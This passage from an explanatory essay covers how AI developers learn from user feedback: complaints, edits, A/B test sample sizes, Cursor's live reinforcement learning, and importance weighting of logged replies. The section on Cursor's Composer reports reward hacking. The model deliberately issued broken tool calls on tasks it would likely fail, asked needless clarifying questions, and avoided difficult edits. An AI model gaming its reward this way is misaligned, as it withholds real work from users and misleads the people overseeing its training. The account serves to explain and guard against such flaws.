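- 13 only said that the reply was wrong.
- 9 were positive.

In Nam and colleagues' logs, about 7% of the developers' messages were negative about the previous reply and 1% were positive. Complaints outnumber thanks partly because a complaint may get the user a better answer. Together, the negative and positive messages provided more than 13 times as many signals as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

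Software that detects this feedback makes mistakes, though. The language model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used found 58 of the 101 instances and raised 76 false alarms, some of them debatable. Google's sentiment labels matched human judgment 75% of the time. Developers often pasted in error messages, which the software at first misclassified as anger.

Even feedback correctly labeled as positive or negative can mislead about whether a reply worked. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the requests behind positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were praising the model for complying with a harmful request, to encourage it to continue. People also thank assistants that have failed them. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) found that many satisfied customers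 leave negative comments in product surveys, probably because they hope the company will fix something.

Some complaints depend on information the user hadn't given. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe may have been fine. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to screen negative feedback for such complaints. It classified only 48% of the cases as applying to everyone who asked the same question. The rest could help personalize an assistant, but would be poor training data for a general one.

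### Do complaints improve the next answer?

A complaint is more informative than a thumbs-down because it often explains what was wrong. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model answer requests that had drawn complaints, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes only the request, and then fine-tuned small models on the new answers. With data from WildChat, a log of everyday ChatGPT use, one small model's score on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, rose from 6.38 to 6.86 when the stronger model saw the complaints. Its score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, fell from 28.0 to 23.4, below the 26.0 it scored before this fine-tuning. One possible reason is that learning to guess unstated wishes makes a model less careful about following clear instructions.

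A reward model didn't favor the new answers either. It scored the answer written with the complaint's help higher 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the automated judges are at fault. They planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase all accounts instead of just the inactive ones. A large model fixed 86% of the errors on its own and 96% with simulated feedback that described the fix. A small model went from 43% to 78%. For the errors that the large model fixed only with feedback, the researchers had a strong language model compare the revisions made with and without it. The judge picked the corrected version only 55% of the time. A plausible explanation is that models have trouble recognizing the correction of an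 error they would not have detected themselves.

In their results on real conversations, fixes also rose, from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one. This evidence is weaker because the test was whether the revision did what the user had asked for, which gave an obvious advantage to a model that had read the user's message. The automated check also agreed poorly with human annotators on these cases (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect), although it had agreed well on the planted errors (0.81).

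So complaints clearly help a model repair its current answer, but it is less certain that they make good training data. Blind spots in the judge could explain some of the WildBench loss, though the same judge scored MT-Bench, where the complaints helped.

### Edits

When people use a model to draft an email, their corrections show what they wanted in much more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down could. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) points out that one edit provides three kinds of training data. The user's version is an example to imitate. It is also presumably better than the draft, so the two form a preference pair. Finally, a developer can treat the number of changes as a negative reward.

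Imitation works well only if people edit thoroughly. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model that wrote the drafts, $\pi^*$ the ideal policy, and $\pi_{\text{edit}}$ the distribution of texts after editing. Suppose that people tend to edit toward better text and that, whatever the draft, they turn it into the ideal text with probability at least $\gamma$. Then

$$\lVert \pi_{\text{edit}} - \pi^* \rVert \;\le\; (1 - \gamma)\, \lVert \pi_{\text{ref}} - \pi^* \rVert$$

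where the bars measure the distance between two distributions. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, the guarantee is only that editing closes a fifth of the gap. A larger log doesn't improve this, because it only teaches the model to imitate half-finished edits more exactly. Preference pairs avoid the problem, since a small improvement still shows which direction is better. They need a log with good coverage instead.

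The researchers tested this with language models acting as users, each with hidden preferences such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. Strong editors enforced all their preferences, while weak editors enforced only some each time. The table shows how much a strong editor still had to change in new summaries, relative to their length.

| Training method | Trained on strong edits | Trained on weak edits |
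|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitating the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

As the theory predicts, imitation failed with weak edits. Preference pairs did better with weak edits but made the model worse with strong ones. Combining the methods worked best for summaries. For emails, preference pairs alone did about as well as the combination when edits were strong, and better when they were weak. The researchers did not test the third approach, learning from the cost, because it was hard to implement.

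Real users are less cooperative than these simulated ones. Misra and colleagues give an unedited draft the best possible score, which is reasonable if the user sent it. But someone who gives up on the draft and writes the email from scratch in another window also leaves it unedited.

### Copying and keeping

Even if people rarely edit a text, a company can record whether they copy or share it. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that doing either without changing the text may be a positive sign, and that recording it doesn't disturb the user. Sharing is a less reliable sign than copying because, as Hong and colleagues note, people also share replies to complain about them.

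Programming tools often measure how many suggestions the user accepts. But a programmer may accept a large block of code and then spend time fixing the part that was wrong, so Ellis, Myers and colleagues also counted how much accepted code people later deleted (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025). They trained an assistant to complete only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer had a decision to make. The 18 participants in their study accepted its suggestions 31% more often than a standard assistant's and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted.

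Both measures favored the same assistant here, and 78% of participants preferred it. But the two measures may not always agree. An assistant could get a very high acceptance rate by suggesting only closing brackets. Nam and colleagues also observe that a chat reply often contains nothing for the user to accept.

### Finished tasks and return visits

Task completion is the signal closest to what most users want. NJFun's designers could measure it because they had assigned the callers' tasks, but an ordinary user's goal is usually unknown. eBay could infer a shopper's goal from a search. The shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English to find products, and the shopper clicked on a product title translated into Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded translations of the clicked titles for using words from the shopper's query. If a shopper typed *candado* for a bicycle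 lock, the translated title should use *candado* rather than *cerradura*, another word for lock.

Training on the logged translations without any reward raised the share of query words that appeared in the translated titles from 46% to 63%, and adding the reward raised it to 68%. Most of the gain therefore came from practice with product titles. The reward barely changed BLEU (34.4 to 34.5). The star ratings had shown a similar pattern. Training on five-star translations improved the system a lot, but so did training on a random selection of the same size. Without that comparison, one could easily have credited the improvement to the shoppers' feedback instead of the training text.

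The researchers had to discard 85% of their search records, mainly so that errors in translating the query or finding the products wouldn't count against the translation of a product's title. Even a valid click also depends on the product's price and picture. In other settings, whether a user completes a task depends on the task's difficulty and the user's skill, so a model that attracts harder questions can look worse than it is.

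Return visits are easy to count for every user, and companies care about them, but they come late and don't indicate which reply was responsible. Nam and colleagues compared developers' average sentiment over four weeks with whether they used the assistant in the following four. The correlation was 0.15, so sentiment accounted for about 2% of the variation in who returned. People also stop using a coding assistant because they have less code to write, and they keep using a poor one if there is nothing better.

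### Why silence is not a negative rating

Most replies get no reaction, and satisfied users are often silent. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains that users often end the conversation once they have what they need. A developer who counted silence as mild disapproval would therefore penalize many good replies and reward those that invite a response.

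Silence is also an unreliable sign of approval. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to check 100,000 WildChat conversations for failures. It flagged at least one in 63% of the conversations. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some users believed a wrong answer, while others left the conversation.

The 79% is partly due to the length of the conversations. Most had only one user message, so the user had no chance to complain. In longer conversations, the figure was 50%. The reviewer also had to guess what each user wanted. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a similar pattern in an older dataset, where annotators marked 48 errors in 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot and users gave feedback in only 11 cases.

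Silence is best treated as missing data. A developer can try to estimate who stays silent and why, or look for other signals. Hong and colleagues count a user's next message as a bad sign if it arrives within 30 seconds and too soon for the user to have read the reply (less than 0.15 seconds per character).

### Close to the goal or plentiful

The most meaningful signals tend to be the hardest to get. An exam score comes close to measuring what a lesson is for, but it arrives weeks later and reflects many replies. Repeated and rephrased requests arrive immediately, and Hong and colleagues found 15,110 of them in sessions that contained only 65 dislikes. But a repeated request doesn't always mean the reply was bad, because the user may just want another poem.

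Edits are a good compromise where people work on the text, since they arrive within minutes, show what was wrong and come from someone with a stake in the result. Where people don't edit the text, developers can use a scarce signal to check a plentiful one. Hong and colleagues set their thresholds for hasty reading by looking at what users did just before clicking dislike. Nam and colleagues found that sentiment was significantly associated with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, though only 32 turns had both a rating and a clear sentiment.

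These checks can show that two signals agree, but both may depend on how the reply seemed to the user. As Nam and colleagues acknowledge, a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. To find out which signals predict success, researchers would have to check whether the code worked.

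## What do live experiments with users cost?

The surest way to find out whether a new reply serves people better is to give it to some of them. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. Random assignment means the two groups, or arms, should otherwise be similar. In the support desk's log, by contrast, staff may have saved reply B for the easy cases. But an A/B test exposes people to an untested version, and the company has to wait until it can tell a real difference from luck.

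### How many replies a test needs

Suppose a share $p$ of replies leads to some outcome, such as a thumbs-up, and a company wants to detect a change of $d$ in that share. The number of independent replies it needs in each arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) derives the 16 from two conventions. The company accepts a 5% risk of detecting a difference when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $d$. The standard error of the measured difference is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. A measured difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting $d$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives $n = 15.7\,p(1-p)/d^2$, and statisticians round the 15.7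 up to 16.

| Share of replies with the outcome | Rise to detect | Replies needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | to 0.11% (a tenth more) | 1.6 million |
| 0.6% | to 0.66% (a tenth more) | 265,000 |
| 3.7% | to 4.07% (a tenth more) | 42,000 |
| 50% | to 55% (a tenth more) | 1,600 |
| 50% | to 52% | 10,000 |

Detecting the same relative rise takes about a thousand times as many replies for a reaction that people leave on one reply in a thousand as for an outcome they reach half the time. The second row matches how often Google's developers rated their coding assistant. They produced 36,000 turns in nine weeks, so filling two arms at that pace would take about two and a half years. Smaller improvements also take more replies to detect, because halving $d$ quadruples $n$.

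These numbers assume that every reply is independent of the others, which is rarely true. Companies usually keep each user on one version throughout the experiment. Ten replies to one person then provide less information than one reply to each of ten people, because someone who likes clicking thumbs-up will do it repeatedly. If each user gets $m$ replies, and the outcomes of any two replies to the same user have a correlation of $\rho$, the company needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many replies. With ten replies per user and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1.9 times as many, so the 1.6 million replies become about 3 million and the 10,000 become 19,000.

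*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) gives a more general formula for users who differ in how much they use a product. In its toy example, the standard calculation gives 1,440 sessions per arm and the corrected one gives 3,986. When the researchers, who work at Apple, applied their method to real tests, one test planned for one week needed four weeks.

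A test with too few users can still produce a striking result. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test of two web pages in which 3 of 82 visitors to one page did what the site wanted, compared with 12 of 75 on the other. The reported improvement was 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. But with about 80 visitors per page, the test had only a 3% chance of detecting a 10% improvement. When a test is that weak, the few results that reach significance greatly exaggerate the effect, and almost half of them can point in the wrong direction.

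Most ideas that companies test also fail. Kohavi and colleagues collected success rates ranging from 8% for Airbnb's search team to 33% at Microsoft, with Netflix and Booking.com at about 10%. If one idea in ten works and tests detect 80% of the ideas that work, a company needs an average of 12.5 tests to find each real improvement. If each test has two arms of 10,000 replies, that takes 250,000 replies. About 22% of the apparent improvements will be false positives.

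The success rate for new language models may be no better. Microsoft recently replaced the three models behind GitHub Copilot's code suggestions with one, in two stages. Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) report in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* that they tested 24 candidate models on users to ship two.

### Waiting for the results

A company with too few users might hope to make up for it by running the test longer. This works poorly if the same people keep coming back. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, studied 500 experiments at YouTube and found that the width of the confidence interval after $T$ days follows

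$$\frac{\text{width after } T \text{ days}}{\text{width after 1 day}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{T} + \rho\,\frac{T-1}{T}}$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between one user's behavior on different days. With new users every day, two weeks would narrow the interval by 73%. For app crashes, which are fairly unpredictable, the actual figure was 58%. For the number of people who use YouTube each day, it was only 24%, because people who came yesterday tend to come today. That figure implies a $\rho$ of about 0.54, so even an endless test would narrow the interval by only about 26%.

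Some outcomes take time to measure, however many users there are. A test of whether people come back next month takes at least a month, so if each new version depends on the last result, a company can improve its model at most twelve times a year. The Copilot team settled for tests of 5 to 14 days. Most lasted at least a week, partly because people's behavior varies by day of the week.

### Users who get the worse version

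Suppose an assistant solves 50% of problems and a new version turns out to solve only 48%. In a test with 10,000 people in each arm, 200 people miss out on help that the old version would have given them. But releasing the new version without a test would have done the same to 2% of all users. So a test usually reduces harm when the company was going to release the model anyway. A test is harder to justify when the company tries unusual replies only to learn from them.

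Users in the Copilot tests lost mostly time and attention. When the final model was tested on its own, users dismissed 12% more suggestions, and about 12% less accepted code was still in place after five minutes. When the team changed how the editor displayed suggestions, the same model lowered dismissals by 10%, though this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of metrics. The team stopped four other tests early, in most cases because users were clearly worse off.

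Companies can limit the damage by testing in stages. Late in the first phase of the Copilot project, Gong and colleagues began checking each model against 19 cases that earlier models had got wrong. Models that passed went on to larger benchmarks and then to trials with coworkers. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a live test of a design tool that started with 1% of users in each arm and rose to 10% after four days. Meta also gives each arm 10% of traffic when it tests its social chatbots, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). In those tests, one of eight new models failed to improve on its predecessor.

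Staged tests don't help much with harm that is rare and serious. Suppose an assistant's advice injures one user in 10,000, and a new version doubles that rate. By Zhou and colleagues' formula for comparing two proportions, a test needs about 235,000 people per arm to detect the change. By then the advice would have injured about 24 people in one arm and 47 in the other. If the injury were ten times rarer, the test would need ten times as many people, but the number of injuries would be the same. A responsible company would investigate the first few cases instead of waiting for statistical significance.

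Experiments can also drive people away. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists harm, burden and disengagement as the main limits on trying new actions on people. One of its examples is a health app that learns when to send reminders. If the app sends too many while experimenting, the user may delete it, and it can then no longer help them or collect their data.

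Asking people's permission for each experiment would be fairer, but it can affect the results. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, and knowing about a test can change how they judge the product. In one internal test, the Copilot team surveyed about 200 of the most active users, who knew they were part of an experiment. Of the 25 who replied, three thought the suggestions had improved and 22 noticed no difference. The team warns that awareness of the test may have influenced the answers. A general notice that experiments are run on the product may be enough for code suggestions, but it seems inadequate for medical advice, where a worse reply can do lasting damage.

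### Hostile users

Some users try to make a system behave badly. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and people quickly got it to post racist messages. Within two days the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologized for its "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets," as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. The episode suggests that a company may have little time to react, but it is weak evidence about what a model learns from feedback, because some of the messages merely repeated what users had told Tay to say.

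Rare signals are especially easy to manipulate. In the test with 1.6 million replies per arm, the old version would get about 1,600 reactions, and the company is trying to detect an extra 160. A small group of people could add that many in an afternoon. Random assignment gives some protection, because a group that clicks indiscriminately will affect both arms about equally. But this doesn't help if the group can tell the versions apart, or if the company trains directly on the clicks.

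### Could simulated users take the risk?

A company could avoid experimenting on people by testing on language models that simulate users. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), who work at Spotify, work out when this would give the right answer. The simulated users don't have to behave exactly like people, as long as the company can calibrate their responses against human ones and the relationship also holds for the new version. But the researchers conclude that such a test is correct "only by assumption," whereas a test on people is correct by design. Simulation would be most useful when the company has no human data on anything like the new version, but the assumptions are then hardest to defend because there is nothing to calibrate against.

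Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has a similar problem in training. It can reproduce a programmer's computer quite faithfully, with the same files and commands, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the person using it is much harder to simulate. Cursor therefore decided to train on real users as well, and published the fullest account so far of what that involves.

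### A new model every five hours

Cursor first tried this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

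$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the best policy makes a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, with a fifth fewer interruptions.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Each cycle has five steps:

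1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens of these interactions and convert the responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Engineers run the new version through a set of tests, including a benchmark drawn from their own coding sessions, to check that it hasn't become worse.
5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users, and the cycle begins again.

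The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. It hurries because it wants its data to be on-policy, or nearly so. The policy gradient, which tells the training program how to change the model, is an average over the model's own actions:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)} \left[ r(s, a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \right]$$

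A log of user reactions gives an unbiased estimate of this average only if the current model produced the logged actions, and after one update the log no longer meets this condition. Cursor could keep training on the old log, but Jackson and colleagues expect this to make learning harder and increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps. To learn how users react to a new version, Cursor has to release it. Even with fresh data, the signal is so noisy that Cursor needs very large batches to make progress.

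Cursor reported that in A/B tests on Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor published no confidence intervals, but it has enough users to measure changes of this size. If half of all edits normally stayed, detecting a relative rise of 2.28% would take about 31,000 independent edits per arm.

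Live experiments make it harder to tell what caused an improvement. Users may complain less simply because the model is faster. A model can also raise the share of its edits that users keep by attempting only easy ones, and Composer did at one point learn to avoid difficult edits.

### The advantage of doing nothing

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid call, reasonably assuming the call was a glitch. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a failed attempt lowered its reward and a discarded example didn't count.

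Tab uses the same calculation to determine whether to show a suggestion, but here nobody intended it. Suppose a successful task gets a reward of 1, a failed one gets −1, and a broken call gets 0. A real attempt with probability $p$ of success has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so a broken call has the higher expected reward whenever $p$ is below 50%. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

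In the other case, Composer began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, much as Levine wanted ChatGPT to. But the reward didn't penalize asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Engineers noticed this in their monitoring data and changed the reward to stop it.

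Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking both more likely and harder to get away with. The model can exploit a flaw in any part of the system that turns behavior into a reward. But real users complain when they can't get their work done, and their complaints help reveal the flaw, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score.

That is only partly reassuring. Complaints correct the model only if the reward takes them into account, and in the first case Cursor discarded the examples that would have shown the problem. In the second, Cursor found a problem through monitoring that the reward had not captured. Until Cursor fixed these problems, its users got broken calls and unnecessary questions. These are tolerable in a code editor, where the user can see that nothing has happened and try again, but in a health service a question that delays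 urgent advice could be dangerous.

### Who can afford this?

Few organizations share Cursor's advantages. It has an enormous number of interactions, it controls both the editor that records them and the model that learns from them, and most tasks are short enough that it gets feedback within an hour of an edit. As agents take on longer jobs, Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of one change. A five-hour cycle will be impossible for tasks that take a day to judge.

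The model itself is expensive too. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, trained it further on code, and then put it through large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. Training on live users adds to that expense. Cursor's announcement of a later version, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, attributes its improvements to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. So even a company that can afford to train on live users still does much of its training without them.

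Many more companies can run an ordinary A/B test. Kohavi and colleagues say that A/B tests become useful with thousands of active users, preferably tens of thousands. A company with 2,000 users could detect a change in task completion from 50% to about 56%, so it could identify a major improvement but not the small gains that Cursor reported. It could not run 24 such tests for every two models it ships without exhausting its users' patience.

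### What logs cost instead

An interaction log lets a company reuse what it has already learned from users without exposing anyone to a new model, but it creates other problems, including risks to privacy. A company can often compare two versions in an A/B test using only totals, such as how many people finished their task, but to train on a log it has to keep what people wrote, which may include a diagnosis, a password or an employer's unpublished code.

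Meta runs automated checks for high-risk identifiers before anyone annotates its chatbot logs or trains on them. Nie and colleagues say the aim is to keep out anything that identifies a person. But if 5% of a million conversations contain identifying details, a filter that catches 99% of those still misses 500. Filters also have trouble with stories that contain no names but would still let a friend recognize the person.

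People who agree to use an assistant, or even to take part in a test, have not necessarily agreed to let a company train on their conversations. The company can ask them first, or include everyone who doesn't object. The second approach yields more data, but some users will never have noticed that they had a choice. Users also write about relatives, patients and colleagues, who have no say. Consent is also difficult to withdraw, because deleting a conversation from a log doesn't remove its influence on models already trained on it.

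A company that respects users' choices about sharing their conversations may end up with a log that is less representative of its users as a whole. Lawyers and doctors, for example, have good reasons to refuse, so the log may contain few of their questions. The WildChat log came from people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT, and their requests may differ from those of paying customers.

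People also leave, often because the assistant wasn't helping them. Suppose 1,000 beginners and 1,000 experts try a coding assistant whose terse replies satisfy 90% of experts and 30% of beginners, or 60% overall. A month later, 800 experts and 200 beginners are still using it. Satisfaction in the log is now 78%, although the replies are no better, and a model trained on this log will learn mostly from experts.

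Companies can correct some of this by rebalancing the log. Meta limits each chatbot character to 3% of the conversations in its training samples, and takes at least 10% of the samples from the start of a conversation so that the model also learns to make a good first impression. The coding company could restore its original balance by giving each beginner's conversation four times the weight of an expert's. But that works only if the 200 beginners who stayed are like the 800 who left, and they probably aren't, since those who stayed could tolerate terse replies.

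## How can replies logged from one model train another?

A company can train a new policy on logged replies by giving extra weight to those the logging policy rarely chose. If the new policy would give a reply eight times as often as the logging policy did, each logged instance counts eight times. This is called importance weighting, or inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity is the logging policy's probability of choosing the reply. It works well for a few short replies but badly for long ones, so researchers have looked for ways to repair or replace it.

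### Counting rare replies more heavily

Let $\mu$ be the logging policy and $\pi$ the new one. The new policy's expected reward is an average over its own replies, which the log does not contain. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y \mid x)$ turns it into an average over the logged replies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

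With $n$ logged cases, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The support desk has 1,000 cases. Staff gave A in 900 of them, solving 270, and B in the other 100, solving 60. Suppose a new policy gives B 80% of the time. Each case with A gets a weight of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each case with B gets 0.8/0.1, or 8. The new policy's estimated success rate is $(270 \times 0.22 + 60 \times 8)/1{,}000$, or 54%, compared with 33% for the staff.

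The estimate is right on average, but it depends mostly on the 100 cases with B. A common measure of the loss of precision is the effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which is about 155 here. The standard error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if the company had tried the new policy on 1,000 people. The further the new policy moves from what the staff did, the less the log can tell the company about it:

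| Share of reply B | Weight of A | Weight of B | Effective sample | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the staff) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 33% |
| 13% | 0.97 | 1.3 | 990 | 34% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 5 | 360 | 45% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 8 | 155 | 54% |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 100 | 60% |

A company can use the estimate to judge a policy or to train one. For training, it follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta \hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

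which is the policy gradient with weights added. The weights correct for the fact that an older model produced the replies, so in principle the company doesn't need fresh data after every update.

The propensities have to reflect whatever influenced the choice of reply. Suppose half the cases were easy, and staff gave B in 90 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. Under the new policy, B gets a weight of 4.4 in easy cases and 40 in hard ones, which corrects for the staff's tendency to give B in easy cases. This correction is impossible if the log doesn't record how hard each case looked.

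Sometimes nobody recorded the propensities. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, note that logged replies may come from a different model than the one in training, or from several. They suggest estimating the propensities by supervised fine-tuning on those replies. Maximum likelihood suits this step because the company needs a model that closely imitates the logging policy.

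### Long replies

The weight of a whole reply is the product, over its tokens, of the new model's probability divided by the old model's. If the new model gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

Weights average 1 under the logging policy, so a weight of 17,000 can occur at most once per 17,000 replies on average. A log of 1,000 replies will usually contain no such weight, and the estimate will then tend to be too low. If the log contains one, that reply will count for more than all the others combined. More data reduces the problem only slowly, and longer replies make it exponentially worse.

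The usual remedy is clipping, which caps the weights and so reduces the influence of the replies that the new policy favors most strongly. If the support desk caps the weights at 4, the standard error falls from 6 points to 3, but the estimate for the new policy also falls from 54% to 30%, which makes the policy look worse than the staff.

A KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the logging policy without changing the formula. Large weights then rarely arise, but the policy also improves less. With $\beta$ at 1, the support desk's policy gives B 13% of the time. Its effective sample size is 990, but its solve rate is only one percentage point higher than the staff's.

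### Choosing a prompt instead of a reply

Giving the policy fewer choices also keeps the weights manageable. A company can leave the language model unchanged and learn only which prompt to give it for each user. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* that the policy can be a small model, that the method works even if the company can reach the language model only through an online interface, and that it doesn't risk undoing the language model's safety training.

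The company can also choose prompts at random and record the probabilities, but the weights can still be large. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that if the logging policy chooses uniformly among $K$ options, weighting changes the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between 0 and $K$. With 1,000 prompts, a single click could have a weight of 1,000.

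Different prompts can lead to similar sentences, and Kiyohara and colleagues use this to reduce the weights. Their method compares how often the old and new policies produce sentences like the logged one, using a numerical measure of similarity. A click on one description of a film then also provides evidence about other prompts that would have produced a similar one. Counting only very similar sentences leaves the weights large, while counting loosely similar ones gives credit to sentences that users might not have liked.

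They tested the method on film descriptions, with 1,000 candidate prompts and 50,000 logged cases. On average, it raised the reward about five times as much as the alternatives. But a model trained on film ratings supplied the rewards, so the test doesn't show whether real users would have clicked.

### Systems that always show their top reply

Importance weighting breaks down when a system always shows its top reply, as commercial translation systems generally do. Every logged reply then has a propensity of 1, every other reply has 0, and the objective shrinks to

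$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\, \pi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This no longer corrects for the old system's preferences. Kreutzer and colleagues cite proofs from 2008 and 2010 that learning from such a log is impossible in general. If the support desk's log held only reply A, it would look the same whether reply B solved every problem or none.

A system can partly avoid the problem identified in these proofs when different contexts have something in common. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, point out that a system may translate the same word differently depending on the words around it. A shopping site might translate "lock" as *candado* in one product title and *cerradura* in another, and collect feedback on both. Even if the site never tries two translations of the same title, a model that shares what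 it learns across titles can still find out which word works better. Researchers had seen the same effect in online advertising, where the variety of users and pages provided enough exploration.

This only works for choices that the old system varied. If it never used *candado*, the log contains no evidence about that word. If it used *candado* only for bicycle locks, the feedback may reflect how shoppers feel about bicycle locks rather than the word. A chatbot that samples its replies at random produces a better log, but most possible replies will still be untried.

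### Objectives with the wrong maximum

Suppose three users each asked a different question, and the replies earned rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With every propensity equal to 1, the objective is $(\pi_1 + 0.9\,\pi_2 + 0.1\,\pi_3)/3$, where $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$ are the probabilities that the new model gives those replies. It is highest when all three are 1, so training will make the model repeat even the reply that hardly helped. *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) proves that importance weighting has this flaw too, however the logging policy chose its replies. In the support desk example, A and B are replies to the same context, so raising the probability of one lowers that of the other, but in real conversations the same context rarely occurs twice.

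One repair is self-normalization, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Lowering the probability of one user's reply can now raise the value. The value is 0.67 when all three users' replies have probability 1, and it rises to 0.95 if the third reply's probability falls to 0.

Self-normalization also makes the estimate steadier. Suppose staff had by chance given B in 110 of the 1,000 cases instead of 100, with the same success rates. The ordinary estimate for the new policy would rise from 54% to 59%, but the self-normalized one would rise only to 54.5%. At the support desk, self-normalization cuts the standard error from 6 points to 4, but it adds a slight bias that shrinks as the log grows.

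But self-normalization can teach a model to avoid good replies. In the three-user example, the value rises from 0.95 to 1 if the model also stops producing the second reply, which was nearly as good as the first. Lawrence and colleagues prove that, in general, the objective is highest when the model assigns zero probability to every logged reply except one or more of those with the highest reward. Stopping training early can prevent this.

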